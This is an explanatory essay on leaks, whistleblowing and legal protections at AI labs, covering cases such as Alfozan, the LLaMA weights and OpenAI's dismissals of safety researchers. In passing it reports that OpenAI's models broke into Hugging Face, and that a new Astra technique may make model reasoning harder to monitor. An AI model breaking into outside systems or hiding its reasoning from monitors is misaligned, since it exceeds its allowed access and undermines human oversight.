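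Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, but not with espionage or trade-secret theft. Senior officials still talked about the arrest as if those were the charges. The director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats", and the local US attorney spoke of people who "seek to steal our technology".

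In a memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in jail, prosecutors said he had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 this person wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took to mean that he agreed. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he would not leave until his stock had vested.

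ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave, and a note headed "Riyadh tasks" that included finding an apartment. It adds that his wife left after his arrest on a flight that, according to the memo, the Saudi government had paid for. The article also quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

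A magistrate judge, Alex Tse, at first refused to release Alfozan because he might flee, but on 24 November Tse allowed a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

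The suspicion that Alfozan was serving a foreign state is therefore weaker than the first headlines implied. The messages show that a powerful person wanted to hire him, but not who, if anyone, wanted the recordings. If he did plant the device, he might have hoped to impress a future employer, to profit from what executives said or to serve his country. Conscience is possible in principle, since people do record their bosses to expose them, but no public evidence supports it.

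### Gossip, rivalry and people who change jobs

Many leaks from AI labs are industry news. In May 2025 anonymous Meta engineers told reporters that the company's largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was not ready and that nobody knew when it would be. AIWI counts this as a safety case, partly because of a related accusation that Meta had submitted a specially tuned model to a public benchmark. The engineers may have felt obliged to speak because they thought Meta was misleading people about its models, but they could have said much the same about the delay if they were tired of the project or liked being important to a reporter.

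Rivalry inside a company can also expose its secrets. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published an account of how OpenAI executives had collected dozens of examples of what they considered lies by Sam Altman, with screenshots. The material came from the reporter Keach Hagey's book about Altman, for which she did more than 250 interviews. The executives may have sincerely believed that Altman was too dishonest to run OpenAI. But some of the people involved had fought over control of the company, and a published account of that fight could help or hurt their reputations, so the interviews can't all be assigned one motive.

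Talk between friends at different labs leaves almost no record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that people chatted about the labs' secrets at San Francisco parties. He was arguing for much tighter security, so he had reason to stress the problem, but he had also belonged to those social circles. Friendship and the pleasure of knowing something first are enough to explain such talk, which fits well with Hess's categories of ego and goodwill leaks.

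People who change employers carry knowledge with them even if they copy nothing. A researcher who remembers that a costly experiment failed can save a new employer from repeating it. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so companies there rely on trade-secret law, and courts must separate a worker's general skill from the old employer's secrets. Most people who move want better pay or more interesting work. Some prefer the new company's approach to safety, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, but his reason for moving doesn't show whether he took any secrets with him.

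### Enthusiasm for open models

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone on the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub then jokingly proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page to save bandwidth. Meta had some copies taken down, but the weights had spread too widely to recall, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller models on laptops. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

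Whoever posted the link gave away Meta's valuable model weights and asked for nothing, which suggests enthusiasm for open technology. Mischief would explain the leak nearly as well, since the link was posted on 4chan. The person has never come forward and may not have been a Meta employee, because Meta had given the weights to many outside researchers.

The source of a later leak is better established. In January 2024, a model belonging to the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, didn't seem very angry and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, though his explanation is second-hand.

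Enthusiasm and conscience can overlap as motives. Some people believe it is wrong for a few companies to control powerful AI, and someone who released model weights mainly for that reason would be acting on conscience. The release could still be unwise, because criminals can use the weights too and nobody can take them back.

### Accidents

Some exposures have no motive. In 2023 the security company Wiz discovered that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private files while sharing training data online, including backups of two employees' computers. In March 2026 Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, by mistakenly including a file in a public software package. The company blamed human error. Outsiders quickly copied the code for their own reasons, but the exposure itself does not belong in a count of leakers' motives.

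### Why nobody can give a percentage

The table sorts the main cases by apparent motive. Only some are strictly leaks, because someone who steals a secret or bets on it may not tell anyone else.

| Kind | Example | Evidence of motive | Recipient | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous warning | Reports of child abuse material at xAI | Subject matter; more than 30 sources | Reporters | Moderate |
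| Anonymous warning | Axios report on unreleased models | Similar fears from named colleagues | Reporter | Low to moderate |
| Theft for gain | Linwei Ding | Investor pitches; trial and ruling | His own start-up | High |
| Theft for gain | xAI's claims against Li | Share sale and new job, as xAI tells it | OpenAI, xAI suspects | Low |
| Betting on secrets | Dismissed OpenAI employee | OpenAI's own finding | Possibly nobody | Moderate |
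| Suspected foreign service | Alfozan | Messages about a Saudi job; travel plans | None established | Low |
| Gossip or status | Delay to Meta's Behemoth | Little beyond the content | Reporters | Very low |
| Rivalry | Accounts of Altman's conduct | Earlier fight for control of OpenAI | Reporter and author | Low |
| Openness | LLaMA weights | Free public release | Anyone | Low |
| Accident | Claude Code source | Anthropic's explanation | Anyone | No motive |

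Sixteen of the 30 anonymous stories AIWI tracked (53%) were related to AI safety, but that doesn't show why the sources talked. AIWI also selected the 30 cases itself, and in at least two of the sixteen the main sources were government officials or employees, not lab staff.

It is unclear whether to count leaks by story or by source. The xAI story about child abuse material could count as one leak or more than 30, and the Axios report as one or more than two dozen. Counting by source gives a much higher share of apparent warnings, because safety stories tend to have many sources while a product scoop may need only one or two.

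Cases also become public for reasons unrelated to how common that kind of leak is. Prosecutors bring cases about theft, whistleblower groups collect warnings, and companies can deal quietly with leaks that would embarrass them. Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of AI employees whether they had ever leaked and why, as Kennedy School researchers once asked officials. The most common leak may be a researcher mentioning a failed experiment to a friend at another lab, which will not appear in any collection of cases.

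## Were the researchers OpenAI dismissed over shared information whistleblowers?

OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling confidential information. It fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had earlier blown the whistle inside the company by taking a complaint about security to its board, but the document that OpenAI called a leak was a separate matter. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. They are harder to call whistleblowers, mainly because they say they were doing their jobs.

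### Aschenbrenner's memo and his document

Aschenbrenner, a member of the original superalignment team, wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important algorithms. Nearly everything known about what followed comes from his own account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a few colleagues and senior managers read the memo and mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the executives about security, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

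The alleged leak was a different document. Aschenbrenner had spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached AGI, then sent them to three outside researchers for comments. He says he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to internal slides didn't work for outsiders. OpenAI found the document months later when it searched his files. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team, which implied much the same date. That is a good but incomplete answer, because a deadline for one research team doesn't necessarily reveal when the company expects AGI.

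OpenAI also said Aschenbrenner had not been forthcoming, because at first he couldn't remember who had received the document. It objected that he had told outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. He says a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company. He also says OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

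OpenAI never publicly explained the dismissals in any detail. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that the company did not respond to a request for comment. The first news report, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what Aschenbrenner or Pavel Izmailov, a researcher fired at the same time, had leaked. It described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the previous November. Aschenbrenner was also one of the few employees who had refused to sign a letter supporting Altman during that dispute, so company politics may have played a part. He conceded that he had been undiplomatic, and said OpenAI could reasonably have fired him simply because they disagreed.

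The blogger Zvi argued in *OpenAI #8* that if this account is accurate, OpenAI retaliated against a whistleblower. He said he had seen no denials. The memo fits Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing, because Aschenbrenner reported a practice he thought illegitimate to people who could do something about it. Sending it to the board was not a leak, because the board is part of the company. Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had bypassed the chain of command, but also pointed out that the board exists to check whether OpenAI is following its mission.

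Sharing the document does not meet the definition of whistleblowing, because Aschenbrenner was asking the three researchers for comments on his ideas and reported no wrongdoing to them. If the planning date was confidential, he leaked it; otherwise, he was doing what he says OpenAI's researchers did all the time.

Unlike Ellsberg and Snowden, who thought their government hid too much, Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI protected its secrets too poorly. He could consistently want the company's weights and algorithms secured and general ideas about safety shared. But an employer can fairly expect someone who demands stricter security to be careful with documents.

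The evidence about Leopold Aschenbrenner's motives is favourable but not conclusive. OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an agreement restricting what he could say, and he refused. He then published the essay that made him famous, *Situational Awareness*, and turned it into an investment thesis for a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). He could hardly have foreseen that when he wrote to the board, but by the time he turned down the equity, he may already have had something he wanted to publish.

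### The Astra article and the search for its source

The 2026 dispute grew out of an argument about monitoring AI models by reading their reasoning. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had started a cross-industry position paper that called the chance to do this "new and fragile". Ryan Greenblatt, a former chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, wrote an article urging AI companies not to change their models' basic design in a way that would put that chance at risk.

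Balesni used OpenAI's internal chat system to share a link to Greenblatt's article, and later sent executives a similar proposal. The fullest reporting on what happened next is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). According to a summary of the investigation by Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, OpenAI authorised sharing the proposal with Greenblatt, and the confidential details were removed first.

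In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, but limited the information METR could see. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR hired Greenblatt to speed up its analysis of the AI agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him over Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. METR published its report in late August.

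A few days later, The Information reported that OpenAI was using a new technique in its Astra model. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) dates the article to 1 September, while *This Is the Worst Possible Time for OpenAI to...* (Wright, 2026) dates it to 2 September. Wright explained that the technique could make the model's written reasoning harder for researchers to interpret. It reportedly also improved performance, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to use it and to keep it secret.

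OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which also draws on the Wall Street Journal, says the security team called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their Signal chats. The team found that some of the three had been messaging Greenblatt, reportedly using disappearing messages.

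OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, summarised the first news reports, which said the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, but it did not name the organisation or describe the information.

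On 8 October the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, sent OpenAI's safety oversight bodies an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source for the Astra article and said they did not know who was. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

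The next day, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News.

### What OpenAI and each researcher say

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, never in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still working out its policies as it went on. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, the company's theory is that Greenblatt passed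 information from the researchers to The Information. Greenblatt, who now works at METR, says he received no sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni and gave none to The Information.

Balesni had been trying to get rival companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. The letter says he worked with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from what he shared. OpenAI reportedly also objected to his Signal messages to Greenblatt. Balesni wrote publicly that the company had instead fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

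Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. If this account is right, she disclosed nothing to anyone outside the company, and her case does not belong in a list of leaks. OpenAI may have chosen the phrase "accessing and handling" to cover her case, but it has not given its own version of what she did.

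The letter also mentions a rumour that the researchers had shared a memo meant for the board. They call this a "mistaken assumption" and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

The most important evidence is still private. OpenAI has not published the policies it says the three broke, or said what information they mishandled. Nobody outside the investigation can compare the Signal messages with the Astra article, and if the messages disappeared, perhaps nobody inside it can either. The source of the article is unknown. No fuller account seems to have come out by early December 2026. Leaks on the subject continued after the dismissals, with unnamed people talking to Axios about monitorability by November.

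### Three ways to read the dismissals

OpenAI's theory comes closer to describing whistleblowers than the researchers' own account does. If Korbak or Balesni told Greenblatt about Astra's design because they thought it was dangerous, telling him could have been a way to get something done about it. Greenblatt had campaigned publicly against such designs and was helping METR investigate the company. But all three men deny that Greenblatt was told, and OpenAI has published no evidence that he was.

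The researchers argue that they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their work on limits across companies. This is plausible, since anyone negotiating an agreement between rivals needs executives' trust, and leaking one company's secret technique would damage it. But the article also publicised a danger that the three cared about more than almost anyone, and Korbak had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. OpenAI had reason to question them, but motive and access are far from proof that they were the source.

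Their complaint about monitorability also did little to expose a hidden abuse, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already described the problem publicly. In the letter they quote him as saying that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

The letter is closer to whistleblowing than the earlier contacts were. In it, three former employees told OpenAI's oversight bodies that the dismissals were making their colleagues afraid to raise safety problems. But they wrote it a week after losing their jobs, so it doesn't make the earlier contacts whistleblowing. They also had their own reputations to defend by then.

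The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). That would be retaliation even if they had leaked nothing, but the evidence for it is thin. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which the company endorsed, so expressing alarm about AI was not enough to get someone fired. Working closely with outside investigators may have been riskier. A company can also use a real but minor violation as an excuse to remove people it finds troublesome, and outsiders could detect that only by seeing how it treated others who broke the same rules.

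OpenAI's explanation, that the researchers breached its trust, has some support. An employer can't check what its staff told an outside investigator if the messages disappear, and OpenAI had deliberately restricted what METR could see. It could reasonably object to an unrecorded channel even if no secrets were shared there. But many people use Signal for ordinary privacy, and a missing record is equally consistent with innocent conversation. OpenAI's charge would be much easier to believe if it had told the researchers in writing what they had done wrong.

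The researchers say they were doing ordinary safety work under rules that were still being worked out. OpenAI had brought METR in, and it had reportedly approved sharing Balesni's proposal. On 12 September, during the search for the source, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. A researcher could easily have concluded that the company wanted more contact with outsiders. But those calling the rules unclear are the people accused of breaking them, and OpenAI says the rules were clear. Aschenbrenner's dismissal more than two years earlier had also shown that the company might punish sharing that its researchers considered normal.

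The best explanation of the public evidence is that Korbak and Balesni were collaborating in the ordinary way under unclear rules. This accounts for the approved proposal and the assigned contact with METR, though one or both of them may still have shared something they shouldn't have in their Signal messages. A single message containing Astra's design would change that judgement. Based on the only detailed account available, Wang's case looks more like an accident with email.

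### "This was my job"

Whistleblowers usually admit that they went around the people in charge and argue that they were right to. Ellsberg, for example, never claimed that the Defense Department had asked him to copy the Pentagon Papers. Korbak, by contrast, says OpenAI gave him the task of talking to METR. If he is right, he broke no confidence and has nothing to justify. The difference can also affect a person's legal protection.

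The two claims can overlap, as they did for the Defense Department auditor Near and Miceli describe. Korbak would have been in a similar position if he had told METR that OpenAI was hiding evidence about Hugging Face, but he has not said he did anything like that.

The defence that sharing information was part of their job also gives less evidence of conscience. Someone may take a job liaising with outside auditors out of deep concern about AI, as these three plausibly did after years of safety work. But the individual messages need no moral explanation, because an employee who answers an auditor's questions is doing what the company pays for.

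### Why classification leaves less room for this dispute

A government employee who wants to share a classified file can check its marking and ask whether the recipient has a clearance and a need to know. Outside experts can be checked the same way before they start work. People still dispute whether the information should have been secret, but it is usually clear whether a particular person was allowed to have it. Sending the file over a consumer messaging app would break the rules no matter who received it.

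AI companies have no common system of this kind, and their safety researchers depend on people at other organisations. The same people also keep changing roles. In 2026 Greenblatt was a public critic of new model designs, an approved reader of Balesni's proposal and an investigator for METR. Korbak could properly tell him some things about the Hugging Face logs but might have been forbidden to tell him similar things about Astra's design, even in the same conversation. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, an outside group that studies AI misbehaviour, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Talking to outside researchers is normal for people with such careers, so a company that wants to limit it has to say exactly what is forbidden.

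State secrecy also has a grey zone, the half-authorised leaks that Pozen describes, but it mostly benefits senior officials, who have little fear of punishment. Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs, although they say they too had their superiors' support.

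## What does each kind of discloser risk, and what does the risk show about motive?

A government employee who gives a reporter a classified file can lose their job, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers did, and also spend years in prison. Many people judge a discloser's sincerity by the size of the risk, since few would take a big risk without a strong reason. How well that works depends on what each kind of discloser stands to lose, which the law largely determines.

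### The Espionage Act

The Espionage Act makes it a crime to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, so charges over several documents can add up to decades. Prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully, which courts generally take to mean knowing that the disclosure was unlawful. Someone who leaks a document to expose a crime can know this as well as someone who sells it, so motive is irrelevant to guilt, as Thoelecke (2026) explains in *The Public Interest Defense*. Ellsberg later recalled that when his lawyer asked him at trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge would not let him answer.

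Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defence magazine in the 1980s. He later argued that Congress had meant the Act for spies, not for people who talk to the press, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 1988. Morison said he wanted to alert the public to a Soviet naval build-up, but he also did paid work for the magazine's publisher and hoped for a full-time job there. The court didn't have to decide which reason mattered more.

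Thoelecke writes that the law makes little distinction between a spy and a whistleblower. That is true of the offence prosecutors usually charge, but a separate section on passing defence secrets to a foreign government allows life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. Judges can also consider motive at sentencing.

Besides risking prison, a leaker loses the security clearance that the job depends on. If the leaker publishes a memoir without submitting it for review, the government can claim the profits. In 2020 a court awarded the government more than $5 million from Snowden's book and speeches.

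### Official channels for intelligence staff

Intelligence staff can report some kinds of wrongdoing lawfully. A 1998 law, which the House Intelligence Committee said Snowden should have used, lets an employee or contractor take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may still approach the committees, but only after telling the agency head and getting instructions on how to protect the secrets involved.

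An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or a violation of law, but the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so this channel is of little use to an analyst who thinks a lawful programme is wrong. Rules against reprisals have grown stronger since 2012, and Congress extended them to contractors in 2018, too late to protect Snowden. But people who suffer reprisals must generally appeal to inspectors general and agency heads, and cannot sue.

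Officials can also delay a complaint that meets every requirement. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The committees received it about a month later, after the dispute had become public.

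### Proposals for a public-interest defence

None of these channels lets anyone give classified material to a newspaper. Snowden has said he would return for trial if he could argue that his disclosures served the public. Several scholars have proposed ways to allow that argument.

The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler would give leakers a defence on three conditions, which Thoelecke quotes. They must have reasonably believed that the conduct they disclosed was illegal or amounted to systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance. They must also have taken reasonable steps to limit the harm and used a channel reasonably aimed at informing the public. The government could still defeat the defence by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that the leak threatened specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed the expected benefits. Another law professor, Heidi Kitrosser, would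 have judges weigh the public interest in a disclosure against its harms without simply deferring to officials. A more modest proposal would have judges consider such factors only in sentencing.

Benkler's conditions don't require a good motive, so a vengeful official who carefully exposed an illegal programme could meet them. A sincere official could still fail them by being reckless. Jack Teixeira would fail the third condition because he posted secrets to a private chat group. Reality Winner's case is harder because the report she leaked described Russian hacking, so she would have to argue that the American government's silence about it was the malfeasance.

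Critics ask what entitles one employee to decide what the public should know. Thoelecke replies that a jury would review the decision and require leakers to show that they had tried official channels or that trying them would have been futile. But prosecutors might have to reveal more secrets to prove how much damage a leak threatened.

Congress has shown little interest in changing the law. A 2022 bill would have required prosecutors to prove a specific intent to harm the United States or help a foreign government. But the requirement would not have applied to people who held clearances and had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it would not have helped someone in Snowden's position.

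### What AI lab employees can lose

AI labs usually punish leakers by firing them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that most OpenAI staff work "at will", meaning the company can fire them without giving a reason, and that they could lose large future payouts. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also put at risk the shares staff had already earned.

It can be hard to tell whether a dismissal is punishment for speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

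Companies can also enforce their contracts in court or in private arbitration. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical memoir. Transformer reported that during an onstage appearance, she pointedly stayed silent whenever the conversation approached the subject of Meta.

Blacklisting is the hardest penalty to document, since an employer rarely has to explain why it didn't hire someone. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed the right-to-warn letter by name and later worked at Anthropic, so publicly criticizing one lab doesn't always rule out a job at another. Someone whom a lab has accused of leaking secrets may find it much harder to get hired.

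Disclosing a trade secret can be a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the disclosure would harm the owner. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files for his own company, fits that description. An employee who gave a reporter an alarming test result, without expecting anyone to profit, probably would not. Purpose therefore matters more in these prosecutions than it does under the Espionage Act. State criminal laws vary, and the company could still sue because a civil claim does not require the same intent.

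Since 2016 federal law has also given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. As LawAI explains, the disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press or disclosures about dangers that break no law. The word "solely" could also leave an employee with mixed motives unprotected.

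### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI insiders wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that the company's staff agreements broke an SEC rule against obstructing people who want to report securities violations. According to Transformer, the terms appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. The insiders also objected that staff had to give up their right to SEC rewards for useful tips. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to prevent disclosures to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

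The insiders could make this complaint without showing that any AI model was dangerous. They used a rule that protects investors because no comparable rule protected warnings about AI. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion in rewards to more than 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Money could therefore be part of the motive for reporting to the SEC, although it would not explain a complaint about the contracts' effect on everyone else. No public finding against OpenAI seems to have followed.

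### When a serious danger breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal. When Bullock and Arnold were writing in 2025, an employee who confidentially reported it to a government agency might have had no remedy if the company fired them.

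Most people who build frontier models work in California, where the main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a violation of law to the government or inside the company. It doesn't protect employees who warn about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53, a California AI law in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, shows that the added protection is narrow.

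This part of SB 53 covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, not ordinary engineers or outside contractors. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would not qualify unless they also hurt many people.

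Protected reports can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This burden of proof would make disputes like the one over the January dismissal easier for an employee to win.

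SB 53 also narrows the gap indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by barring all frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a safety promise can therefore be illegal, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation, including those outside the safety teams.

Sources disagree somewhat about how little protection AI workers had before. According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn told TechTarget that about 45 states, including California, have public-policy exceptions that could cover a valid warning of catastrophe even if nobody had broken a law. LawAI agrees that judges have created such protections but says that even a lawyer often can't predict whether they will apply, so they would give limited comfort to an employee deciding whether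 to risk a career.

New York and Illinois have broader general statutes. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations and describe New York as the exception, but Illinois also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to health or safety. Most frontier researchers work in other states, which limits how much these laws help. Both states have also passed laws that impose new duties on frontier developers, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws take effect at the start of 2027 and will give employees more violations to report.

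The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. Unlike the American laws, it can also protect people who go public, for example when earlier reports brought no adequate response or the danger to the public is imminent, but they must still be reporting a breach of EU law. The EU opened a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in late 2025.

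Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senators from both parties, led by Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that May. It would protect AI workers who tell the government or their employer about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or about a security weakness that could let outsiders steal model weights. Employers could not remove these rights by contract. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*. The tracker showed that the bill had not moved beyond committee by June 2026. The bill has wide support, including from 22 groups announced in 2025 in the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But it would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog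 groups.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version of the bill the House had passed with one that had cleared only a Senate committee. Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* that lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of the bill in mid-November. A separate bill from October would protect whistleblowers at any workplace under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026).

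| Law | Protects a warning when no law is broken? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for safety staff reporting catastrophic risks | In force |
| New York and Illinois general statutes | Yes, for substantial and specific dangers | In force |
| EU directive and AI Act | Generally no | In force |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, for substantial and specific dangers | Not passed |

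### How labs trace leaks and handle complaints

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the penalty. In early 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was using a custom version of ChatGPT to find leakers. Security staff reportedly gave it the text of a news story, and it searched internal documents, emails and Slack messages to find where the same information appeared and who had access. This can shorten a list of suspects considerably.

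During the search for the source of the Astra article, OpenAI reportedly checked researchers' personal phones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about the dismissals. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal.

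Labs have an interest in staff complaining internally first. OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Transformer reported about a year later that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish one. Transformer found that OpenAI's policy gave few specific guarantees. Reports also went through the legal team, whose job includes defending the company against those complaints. OpenAI had not committed to publishing how often staff used the process or what came of their reports. Another AI company, which AIWI would not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for labs to publish such policies.

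SB 53 now requires large developers to let safety staff report catastrophic risks and violations anonymously. The company must update the person who reported every month and share the reports at least quarterly with its directors and officers, except any accused in them. It must also tell these employees about their rights. Luskin (2025) credits this feature, among others, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

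A process can meet all these requirements without changing a decision. According to Casar's letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### From cost to motive

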